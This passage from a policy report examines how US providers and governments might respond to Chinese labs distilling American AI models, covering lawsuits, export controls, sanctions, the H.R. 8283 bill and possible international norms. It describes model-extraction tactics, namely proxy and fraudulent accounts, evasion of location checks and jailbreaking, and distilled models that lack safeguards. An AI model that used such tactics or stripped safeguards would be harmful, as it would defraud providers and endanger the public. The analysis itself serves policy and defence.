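The public has often responded to providers' complaints by saying that the providers also took others' work without permission. Tangermann summed up this charge as "They robbed the robbers" in *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission*. Disputes over Anthropic's sources have continued since it settled with authors. In 2026 Sony Music and Warner Chappell accused it of taking lyrics and sheet music, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*.

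A provider's own misconduct has limited force as a legal defence. Under the doctrine of unclean hands, a court can refuse an injunction to a plaintiff that has itself behaved badly, but the misconduct normally has to concern the same dispute. A provider's use of pirated books has little to do with whether a reseller lied about 5,000 accounts. Whether it is fair for providers to object is a separate question.

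The charge could still make a suit more expensive. The developer would demand documents about the provider's own scraping, and authors and websites suing the provider could use anything that became public. The provider might also have to say whether it had ever distilled a competitor's models. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

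OpenAI could sue xAI in California without involving foreign courts, but it does not appear to have done so. The difficulty of enforcing judgments in China therefore cannot fully explain the absence of lawsuits. Weak claims over training, small provable losses and the risk of an unfavourable precedent probably also deter providers from suing. Lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that a long court battle offers little benefit in such a fast-moving industry.

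Resellers may be better targets than developers because they agreed to the terms, made the false statements and often depend on websites and payment services that a US court can reach. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen API keys to enter its Azure OpenAI service and resell access to people making harmful images. Microsoft relied on the CFAA and the DMCA, among other laws, and a federal court in Virginia let it seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft later named defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The case did not involve distillation, but a similar order against the reseller in the example could close its shop and perhaps reveal who bought the 5,000 accounts.

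## What can governments do with sanctions, export controls and new laws?

A provider that sues a Chinese lab may win a judgment it cannot collect. The US government can act without a lawsuit, using administrative orders to cut a foreign company off from American chips, investors or banks, partly on secret evidence. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have used any of these powers against a company for distillation. It has named the companies it suspects and tightened chip controls that apply to Chinese labs whether or not they distil.

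### Powers the government already has

A Just Security article on penalising distillers reviews the main options, which differ in what officials must show and in how much they would hurt a lab.

| Instrument | What the government must show | Effect on the company | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce Department) | Reasonable cause to believe that the company acts against US security or foreign policy | Suppliers need a licence for US goods, software and technology, which Commerce normally refuses | Investment, payments and probably answers from an API |
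| Emergency sanctions (president and Treasury) | A national emergency arising abroad, and conduct that the sanctions order covers | Its property within US reach is frozen, and Americans may not deal with it | Business with no American connection |
| Treasury list of Chinese military companies | Work in China's defence or surveillance sectors | Americans may not buy its traded shares | Chips, API access and companies without traded shares |
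| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | That it is a Chinese military company | It loses defence contracts, under rules that start in 2026 and 2027 | Chips, API access and most investment |
| Prosecution | Proof of a crime beyond reasonable doubt | Fines, and prison for individuals | Anyone who stays in China |

The Entity List has the lowest threshold. To add a company, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. According to Just Security, the false accounts and evaded location checks meet this standard. That is probably right if the agencies have records connecting the accounts to a lab. They would not have to show that the lab trained on the answers or that its model improved.

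A listing would mainly limit a lab's access to chips. In January 2026 the administration began reviewing sales of some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. A listing would restore the presumption of refusal for the listed company. By 11 May Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Listing Alibaba would therefore remove its permission to buy the chips without interrupting a current supply.

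Listing a lab would do little to stop the distillation itself. Export controls cover goods, software and technology, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated remote use of software as a service that falls outside them. Distillers already get access to models through resellers, and a listed lab could keep doing so with an ordinary internet connection.

Putting a company on the Entity List may change little. The US Commerce Department listed Z.AI (also called Zhipu) in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI, not for distillation. About a year and a half later, by Anthropic's count, the company made 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in 17 days. Anthropic also says that SenseTime, on the list since 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, trained on purchased Claude transcripts.

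The listing also did not keep Z.AI from building strong models. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The listing may still have slowed Z.AI by restricting its access to American chips. But it gives Z.AI no reason to stop distilling, because the company would stay on the list for its military work even if it stopped.

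The threat of a listing could influence Moonshot or MiniMax more, if either wants to buy American chips. Just Security recommends telling companies what they must do to have a penalty lifted, such as dismantling their networks of false accounts. Without such conditions, a listed lab would be in the same position as Z.AI.

Listed companies can also reorganise to avoid restrictions. Just Security cites findings by Kharon, a risk-intelligence firm, that Chinese technology companies set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of a listing. A US Commerce Department rule extends restrictions to companies that are at least half owned by listed parties, but the government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

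### The companies on the lists

A US interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, along with the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Distillation was probably not the reason the panel chose this group, since it includes a chipmaker.

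On 23 November Commerce listed Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six related companies because it was concerned that they were diverting advanced chips to China. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, objected that these entries lack "Footnote 4", which extends a listing to foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says, however, that a separate rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are made. The dispute matters for any future listing of a distiller because Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's AI chips.

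Alibaba is now on the Pentagon's list, again for reasons other than distillation. The listing doesn't by itself cancel the chip approvals, and it doesn't restrict access to an American API. Just Security considers the two military lists useful partly because they can harm a company's reputation, since foreign investors and universities may avoid a company that Washington calls military. But to add a company, officials would have to show that it is connected with China's armed forces or with its defence or surveillance industries, and distillation doesn't establish such a connection.

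### Emergency sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the US president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. An existing order on cyber-enabled theft might cover distillation, but Just Security argues for a new order specific to distillation, because it could include penalties short of a complete ban.

One such penalty would bar American cloud companies from renting AI training compute to labs on the Entity List. Another would freeze the assets of individual executives and engineers, and of the resellers who supplied the accounts. The president would block all dealings with the labs, and with the companies they own, only if the labs continued their unauthorised distillation. Foreign cloud companies that kept serving those labs or companies would then risk sanctions too.

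Sanctions, like lawsuits, look more promising against resellers than against labs, because resellers depend on payment services and websites that American authorities can reach. Resellers may also lack government backing. But a small reseller can reopen under a new name, so officials would have to update the sanctions quickly.

Even a complete ban would leave published weights in circulation. IEEPA does not allow the president to restrict trade in "informational materials", and a court might have to decide whether model weights qualify. Other Chinese labs can also learn from a sanctioned lab's open models and papers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) cites research describing this spread of knowledge, which penalties against named companies cannot easily prevent.

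### Prosecution

In April the House Select Committee on China recommended referring distillation cases to the Justice Department and treating extraction as industrial espionage, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The Economic Espionage Act punishes the theft of trade secrets with up to 10 years in prison, or up to 15 if the thief knew or intended that it would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

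Like a provider in a civil suit, prosecutors would find it difficult to identify the secret in answers that the provider sells. To get the longer sentence, they would also have to prove the benefit to a government. The agencies' claim that Beijing was "likely" aware of the campaigns is not nearly enough to prove this, because a government can know about a theft that a company commits for its own benefit.

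Fraud is easier to prove. Under federal law, anyone who uses electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception faces up to 20 years in prison. The law fits the use of stolen cards and false names well. But if a reseller paid full price under a false name, prosecutors would have to persuade the court that access to a model counts as property.

Indictments of people in China would rarely lead to trials, since China does not extradite its citizens to the United States. They would still restrict the defendants' travel, and resellers in other countries might face arrest. An indictment would also include specific facts about specific people, which the agencies' September advisory mostly lacked.

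### The White House memorandum

Michael Kratsios sent his memo of 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. In it, he accuses foreign entities of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, and of jailbreaking models (tricking them into ignoring their restrictions).

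Kratsios made four commitments on the administration's behalf:

- to share information with American AI companies about foreign distillers and their tactics;
- to help the companies coordinate their defences;
- to work with industry on best practices for detecting and stopping distillation;
- to "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable".

Only the last of these concerns punishment, and the government could keep it without punishing anyone. Just Security argues that the vagueness is useful because it leaves room to bargain. The vagueness helps only if Chinese labs believe penalties may follow, and the decision to hold off on penalising DeepSeek gives them reason to doubt it.

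The administration has acted on the other commitments. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. The September advisory then described the distillers' methods to providers and recommended defences.

### What the House bill would count as an attack

The main bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), would give the government a legal definition of unauthorised distillation. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. One of the following must also be true of the requests:

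- they get around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or location restrictions;
- they use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- they violate terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to develop another model.

Meeting any one of these criteria is enough to count as an "attack", so a foreign company that opens an account in its own name, pays the full price and then trains a model in breach of the provider's terms has committed one. The provider could also change what counts as an attack by rewriting its terms.

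The bill names China and Russia as countries of concern, but an "entity of concern" can be any foreign person or organisation that conducts or attempts an extraction attack on an American company's closed model. If a university in Paris repeated the s1 experiment by training a small model on 1,000 answers from an American provider that forbids this, the president could sanction the university. The bill would not cover an American university that did the same.

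Supporters can reply that the bill excludes any training the provider permits and does not require officials to impose sanctions. Officials would be very unlikely to pursue a university over 1,000 answers, but the university's lawyers could not rely on that, and some researchers would probably drop legitimate projects.

Congress could remove most of this risk by deleting the clause about terms of service and the word "contractual" from the clause about access controls. The large campaigns that Anthropic describes would still qualify, because they relied on false accounts and evaded its location restrictions. These changes would mainly protect people who distil openly under their own names, who are the least threatening group and the easiest for a provider to sue.

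The definition also misses some conduct that worries providers. It depends on how someone sent requests to the model, so it may not cover a lab that buys transcripts from a data vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did. The bill may not cover the vendor either, because its separate category for resellers covers those who provide access to accounts, not those who sell saved answers.

That category also includes any foreign business that knowingly helps people in China get around a provider's location restrictions, even if its customers are not distilling models. The bill exempts services that only disguise a user's location so that people can reach the internet for free expression.

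### From assessment to penalties

The bill would give the State Department, working with other agencies, 180 days to determine who has carried out extraction attacks and who has supplied the accounts. The assessment would also have to cover the distillers' methods, any help from foreign governments, the damage done, how reliably different methods detect an attack, and a plan for working with allies. A report to Congress would follow within 210 days of enactment, with annual updates for three years.

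Officials could use several indicators to infer that someone meant to train a model: the volume and timing of requests, their concentration on particular skills, the coordinated use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used much the same indicators in February. They are reasonable grounds for an investigation but weak grounds for a penalty, because honest customers can produce similar traffic. Under the bill, officials would weigh all the circumstances. The bill should also require some evidence of training before they name a company.

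The State Department would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those who had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the assessment would be due by 30 June. A list covering the year before that date could include DeepSeek for the 14 days of activity in July 2026 that Anthropic reported, but none of the three labs for the 16 million exchanges reported in February.

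The list could remain online for up to five years. The bill as introduced includes no procedure for companies to contest their listing. It also protects confidential information supplied by providers, so a company could be listed without seeing the logs used as evidence against it.

Just Security argues that the process improves on the present debate, which depends largely on what the affected companies choose to disclose. The unclassified report to Congress could show how much distillation contributed to a particular lab's models, which Just Security concedes is not clear from the public record. The report would be most useful if the agencies had someone outside the affected companies check the logs.

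The bill's provision on the Entity List has a drafting problem. Commerce and other agencies would have to decide within 210 days of enactment whether to list the attackers, but the text covers only those identified through the routine monitoring that begins once the assessment is complete. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the decision would cover only attacks from the following 30 days, and none of the campaigns reported so far. Just Security reads the provision as covering everyone the assessment identifies, which may be what the sponsors intended.

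The Commerce Department could add the earlier distillers to the Entity List without the bill, because foreign companies that act against US security are already eligible. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, nevertheless counts eligibility as one of the bill's benefits. The bill does add a deadline for a decision.

The bill allows the president to sanction both past and future attackers under IEEPA by freezing their property and banning dealings with them. It does not make distillation itself a crime, but anyone who breaks the sanctions faces penalties, for example an American company that keeps selling services to a blocked lab. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

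The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the work required by the bill would need the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million through 2031, and that the bill would affect "very few additional people and entities". That forecast is plausible if the government uses the law sparingly. It also suggests that the bill would mainly produce information.

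### Where the bill stands

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later as part of a package of export-control bills. It has 21 cosponsors, 19 of them Republicans, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283*. In June Huizenga proposed adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. His text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), is almost identical to the original but puts the Commerce Department in charge of the assessment and the public list. It keeps the clause on terms of service and the odd timing of the Entity List decision.

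H.R. 8283 does not seem to have made it into the final package, and neither chamber appears to have passed it separately. Unless enacted, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. In early December congressional leaders cleared three other bills for inclusion, which would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and require a way to track exported chips (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a narrower bill from October, which would have the federal standards institute write guidance on distillation.

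### The House committees' November report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. The report concludes that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This is a stronger claim than the public evidence supports. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor. Those companies could explain why Americans use Chinese models, but they are unlikely to know how Chinese labs trained them. For evidence of extraction, the committees also drew on the September advisory, classified briefings and consultations with American developers.

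The committees group their recommendations under five headings, two of which directly concern distillation. "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses" takes up about five pages and "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction" about one. The other three headings cover building American open-weight alternatives, finding out where Chinese models are in use, and setting lasting rules with allies.

The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of some American systems. Such a ban would differ from an export control because it would reduce what a lab could earn from a model trained on Claude's answers, rather than stop the lab from collecting them. It would also apply to Chinese models made without distillation, so it is poorly targeted as a penalty for distillation.

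### The rule on overseas computing

Chinese labs have been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centres instead of importing them. A US Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule covers access through intermediaries and counts linked data centres together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also applies to chips already installed if the data centre later gives a Chinese company that much access.

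The rule places duties on chip suppliers and data-centre operators. A supplier needs a licence if it knows about the Chinese customer. If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it. Operators already serving Chinese companies have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

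The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The figures in DeepSeek's V3 report give an idea of what that allows. V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. At that rate 750 chips would need

$$\frac{2{,}788{,}000}{750 \times 24} \approx 155 \text{ days}.$$

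A lab could therefore still train a model like the original V3 in about five months without crossing the threshold. Training such a model on the 32 billion tokens estimated earlier for Anthropic's February count would take less than eight hours.

The rule therefore makes it much harder to train a model of several trillion parameters or run large-scale reinforcement learning, but it hardly hinders the use of distilled data. Like other chip controls, it may even give labs more reason to distil.

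The same rule formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, which covered copies of a model but not answers sent through an API.

### Retaliation and costs at home

China could retaliate against American AI companies, but they have little business there to lose. Just Security considers minerals the greater risk. The United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which many advanced products need, and China has already restricted exports of critical minerals. Just Security recommends linking each penalty to documented conduct and preparing for shortages. This might limit the dispute, but China would decide for itself whether a penalty was fair. The delay over DeepSeek suggests that the fear of retaliation already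 protects Chinese companies.

China could also copy the American approach. H.R. 8283 protects only models owned by Americans, although China's commerce ministry says that US companies distil Chinese models too. The US government would find it hard to criticise a Chinese law that punished foreigners for breaking a Chinese developer's terms if it had passed the same rule itself.

American businesses would bear some of the cost of sanctions. Cloud companies would have to check whether their customers belonged to a sanctioned lab, and companies that had built products on its open-weight models would need to find out whether they could keep using them. The Congressional Budget Office expects small losses because it expects few targets. But the House committees found Chinese open-weight models "already widely used across the American economy", and blocking a company as large as Alibaba would also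 affect American shareholders and customers. The Treasury could reduce the disruption by granting exemptions and time to wind down contracts, as it often does.

Just Security replies to all these objections that distillers face a "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost". That was a fair description when it appeared in March 2026. Since then, better safeguards have reportedly slowed Z.AI and Moonshot, and no listing has visibly achieved as much. Government penalties make most sense against people whom safeguards cannot reach, such as resellers who deal in stolen accounts and vendors who sell transcripts. H.R. 8283 as introduced may not cover the vendors.

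### Other governments

The US government has taken most of the measures aimed specifically at distillation. Other governments have restricted Chinese AI services for other reasons. In early 2025, for example, Italy's data-protection authority blocked DeepSeek over its handling of personal data, and Australia banned it from government devices for security reasons.

The EU and Britain could use their sanctions regimes for cyber-attacks, which allow them to freeze the assets of people responsible for unauthorised access to computer systems. They would first have to decide whether opening a customer account under a false name is serious enough to qualify. They also have less reason than the United States to take the risk of imposing sanctions, since the providers that have reported large campaigns are American.

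Countries that host data centres may matter more to the American strategy. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These records could help the US Commerce Department find out who is renting restricted chips, though they would not show whether a tenant had trained a model on the answers of another company's model.

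## What norms could govern training on another company's outputs?

Under H.R. 8283, distillation could count as an attack simply because it breaks a provider's terms of service, so each provider could write the rule that its rivals had to follow. Rivals and foreign governments have little reason to respect such a rule. They are more likely to respect a norm, a standard of conduct that most of those concerned accept even where no court enforces it. In a February brief, the Frontier Model Forum said it hoped to help the industry "develop shared norms around responsible model use", but it did not propose any.

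### What companies already do

American companies also train on competitors' outputs. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, has used OpenAI's to some extent. Musk also testified in April 2026 that using other AIs "to validate your AI" is standard practice, according to TechRound. Validation may only mean comparing two models' answers, which is not distillation unless the company trains on the results.

Musk's remark that AI companies generally distil one another is weak evidence, because he had an interest in making xAI's conduct look normal. His admission that xAI distilled OpenAI's models is much stronger evidence, because he made it while suing OpenAI. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) describes distillation as common but "becoming less and less accepted".

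Thinking Machines, an American start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, used a competitor's outputs openly. In July it released an open-weight model called Inkling, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) drew attention to its use of data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to the company's announcement, *Inkling*, post-training began with fine-tuning on data from several open-weight models, including Kimi. Most of the computing power went into reinforcement learning, and a small fraction into this fine-tuning.

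Moonshot allows others to train on K2.5's outputs. It published the model under a lightly modified MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict this use. DeepSeek's terms for R1 expressly permit distillation. Meta once banned developers from using Llama's outputs to improve other language models, but in 2024 it began to allow this if the new model's name started with "Llama".

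Inkling gives some support to the Chinese commerce ministry's claim that Americans distil Chinese models. But Thinking Machines had permission and disclosed the practice, whereas Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling without permission or disclosure. Consent can also be hard to trace. US agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data extracted from American models. If the same is true of K2.5, Inkling may have been trained indirectly on the outputs of Claude or GPT without their providers' permission.

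### Four possible norms

A norm can work only if it is clear enough to follow, outsiders can check whether companies follow it, and the companies and governments concerned are willing to accept it.

| Norm | Clarity | Who could check it | Likely acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on a competitor's outputs without consent | Poor for web pages, grading and second-hand outputs | Someone who can inspect the training data | Closed-model providers, but probably not Beijing or many open-weight developers |
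| No deceptive access, whatever the later use | Good for stolen cards and false names, disputed for location | Providers, payment companies and auditors | Potentially broad |
| Paid or reciprocal licensing | As good as the contract | The parties to the contract | Companies willing to deal with each other |
| No restriction on training | Complete | Nobody needs to | Many open-weight developers, but not closed-model providers |

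Requiring consent would match most providers' current terms, but the rule becomes unclear once the original customer shares the outputs with others. DeepSeek says that the web pages it used to pre-train V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models. If that counts as a violation, most developers who train on the web are probably breaking the rule, but if it doesn't, a distiller could evade the rule by having somebody else post the answers online first. Limiting the rule to developers who knowingly collect a competitor's outputs would solve part of the problem, but someone would then have to prove what the developer knew, which a watermark cannot show.

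A ban on deceptive access would avoid these questions because it concerns how someone obtained the answers. Policy experts who favour this approach argue that distillation is neither theft nor hacking, and that the wrongdoing begins when someone gets around a provider's safeguards, according to a summary by IIPLA, an association of intellectual-property lawyers. Even the American officials who accuse Chinese labs accept that distillation can be legitimate. Kratsios called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of open and competitive AI development, and China's commerce ministry calls the technique neutral. Neither government therefore needs the other to condemn distillation itself.

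This norm is also easier to check, because a provider could show an auditor its records of payments, identities and banned accounts without anyone entering a Chinese lab. Linking the accounts to a particular lab would still be difficult, but the auditor wouldn't have to find out what the lab did with the answers.

The main obstacle is that Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a programmer in Shanghai who uses it through a reseller to fix a bug is also getting around the company's controls. Chinese officials are unlikely to endorse a norm that obliges them to enforce an American company's sales policy. They might accept a narrower ban on using stolen payment cards, stolen API keys or invented identities, since Chinese competition law already bans obtaining another company's data by fraud. But even this ban would make it much harder for Chinese labs to use Claude, so officials might still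 object.

The norm would also need to cover purchased transcripts. A lab that buys transcripts from a data vendor may deceive nobody, even if the vendor recorded them without the users' knowledge. The norm could ban labs from buying transcripts that they know, or should know, were obtained by deception or recorded secretly. China has its own reason to support such a ban, because Chinese users' private data also passes through the resellers.

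Licensing would let companies agree in advance on what each may do with the other's outputs, but they would struggle to agree on a price. Suppose a provider expects a rival's distilled model to cost it $50 million in lost sales. At $25 per million tokens, the 32 billion tokens estimated earlier for Anthropic's February count would bring in only $800,000. To recover the $50 million, the provider would have to charge about $1,560 per million tokens, more than 60 times its usual price. Few rivals would pay that if they could train on an open-weight model's answers for the cost of running it.

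Licensing is more realistic for older models or narrow skills, where the provider has less to lose. A reciprocal licence, under which each company may train on the other's outputs, would suit companies of similar strength but offer little to a company well ahead of its rivals. Neither kind of licence would help the accused Chinese labs unless providers such as Anthropic first agreed to do business with them.

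Opponents of restrictions argue that distillation spreads useful skills cheaply and keeps a few companies from controlling the best models. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), American advocates of open-weight models increasingly regard distillation as legitimate. Closed-model providers reply that it lets competitors copy the results of their expensive research. If they couldn't object, they would probably hide more of their models' output or sell to fewer customers. Nobody knows how much investment would be lost, partly because nobody has measured how much distillers gain.

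A norm could ban fraud but let developers train on any answers they obtained honestly, while providers remained free to refuse customers. An American rival could then buy answers under its own name and train on them. Providers would dislike this, but they could stop selling to that rival. A ban on deceptive access has the best chance of wide acceptance because it doesn't require anyone to settle whether distillation is fair competition.

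### Can providers object if they trained on others' work?

Providers trained their models on books, articles and web pages, mostly without asking the authors. When authors sued, providers defended this as lawful learning from text. Critics argue that if a provider doesn't need a novelist's consent to learn from her books, it cannot demand that competitors get its consent to train on its model's outputs.

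Providers can reply that their customers accepted a contract. But many websites also forbid scraping in their terms, and Reddit's suit against Anthropic alleges a breach of such terms. The contract argument is therefore much more convincing from a provider that has respected other people's terms.

They can also reply that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, whereas a language model does not replace a novel. This is true of most novels, but less true of news articles, reference works and answers on programming forums, which people often consult for the same things they now ask a chatbot.

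A third reply concerns how the material was obtained. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The same distinction between training and acquisition would allow a lab to train on Claude's answers but not to obtain them with stolen cards. Anthropic can hardly reject this distinction, since half of the ruling went in its favour. A provider that supports the ban on deceptive access is therefore fairly safe from the charge of hypocrisy, as long as it has stopped using pirated material. Providers that want a consent rule are much more open to that charge, and could answer it only by giving authors the same right to refuse.

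None of this affects the safety argument. If a distilled model helps people build weapons because its developer left out the safeguards, the victims have done nothing hypocritical. But the same argument applies to an unsafe model that a lab built without distillation, so it supports safety rules for all models better than it supports a special rule for distillers.

### What would researchers and safety testers need?

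The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every extraction method in its brief also has benign uses. A consent rule that covered only training wouldn't affect safety testers, who normally just record and score a model's answers. It would affect researchers who study distillation. Both s1 and Gudibande's study of imitation models required training on a closed model's outputs.

The rule could exempt published, non-commercial research below a fixed size. A limit of 60,000 examples would cover s1's full pool of 59,000 and the Shanghai project's 10,750. It would be well below the 400,000 exchanges in Xiaomi's campaign, the smallest for which Anthropic gave a count in September. But the student models in s1 improved sharply after training on only 1,000 examples, so a small project can still be valuable to a developer. A lab could also divide its collection among friendly universities to stay under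 the limit. Researchers who use the exemption should therefore have to name the teacher model and disclose who paid for the work.

A ban on deceptive access would also stop testers from hiding their identity, which some do to make sure they get the same model as ordinary customers. These testers could register each test in advance with an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The body would keep their names from the provider until the test ended and vouch for them if the provider closed their account. Testers would still have to pay for access and would not be allowed to use stolen credentials.

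Computer security has a precedent from 2022, when the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed a letter asking AI companies for similar protection from lawsuits and account bans. An exemption from a distillation norm would be incomplete without such protection, because a company can cut off a researcher's access to a model long before any court considers the case.

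### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The State Department sent a cable dated 24 April 2026 to warn other governments about the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up", according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The department also claimed in the cable that models from covert distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original system".

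That claim gives foreign customers a reason to be cautious, but it is somewhat at odds with the US government's view that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. It may persuade few customers. Many governments had already banned their officials from using DeepSeek over privacy concerns, yet its models remained among the most used on international platforms for open models.

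The warning came weeks before Trump visited Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called similar White House accusations baseless and said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to The Nightly's *US issues global warning over allegations China is stealing intellectual property*. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai said the cable extended America's domestic policy agenda into diplomacy. It also argued that Washington had applied an older story about stolen intellectual property to distillation, and that this was a sign later export controls and sanctions would target models and algorithms more directly.

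The two governments came closer to discussing a norm in July. At meetings in Chengdu, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments, Khaleej Times reports. Three people described the American warning, but only one, a US official, described the Chinese reply, and China's internet regulator did not comment.

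On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft". At least in these accounts, both sides have accepted that there is a line, but neither has said where it is. Since existing intellectual-property law covers distillation poorly, the Chinese offer commits Beijing to very little until someone defines the forbidden conduct. A definition based on the use of stolen cards and false identities would test the offer better than another general accusation of theft.

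Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump made clear he did not want closer integration, saying the US was ahead and "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover shared risks, ways of testing models before release and human control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not list distillation, but joint work on testing could still help, for instance by establishing whether distilled models keep their safeguards.

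The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state outlet. *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he also sought cooperation on AI and cross-border data flows at the wider summit, and that APEC's leaders adopted a document on innovation.

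Neither government appears to have announced anything on distillation, though the leaders may have discussed it privately. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) quotes analysts who saw few concrete American gains and notes that Beijing's account of the meeting left out chip controls. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

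### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The closest precedent dates from September 2015, when Xi Jinping visited Barack Obama in Washington. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime and to hold regular ministerial talks. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, which made it easier for both governments to accept. That November the G20 leaders endorsed almost the same rule.

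Intrusions fell, but it is hard to credit the agreement because most of the decline came before it. The security company FireEye counted about 60 active network break-ins by suspected Chinese groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016, with the decline beginning in mid-2014. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the fall may reflect hackers getting better at hiding. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that someone tried to break into one of its customers' networks the day after the two presidents announced the deal.

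American pressure probably contributed. In May 2014 the US indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and in the weeks before Xi's visit US officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions. Xi also had domestic reasons to rein in hackers. He was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private profit.

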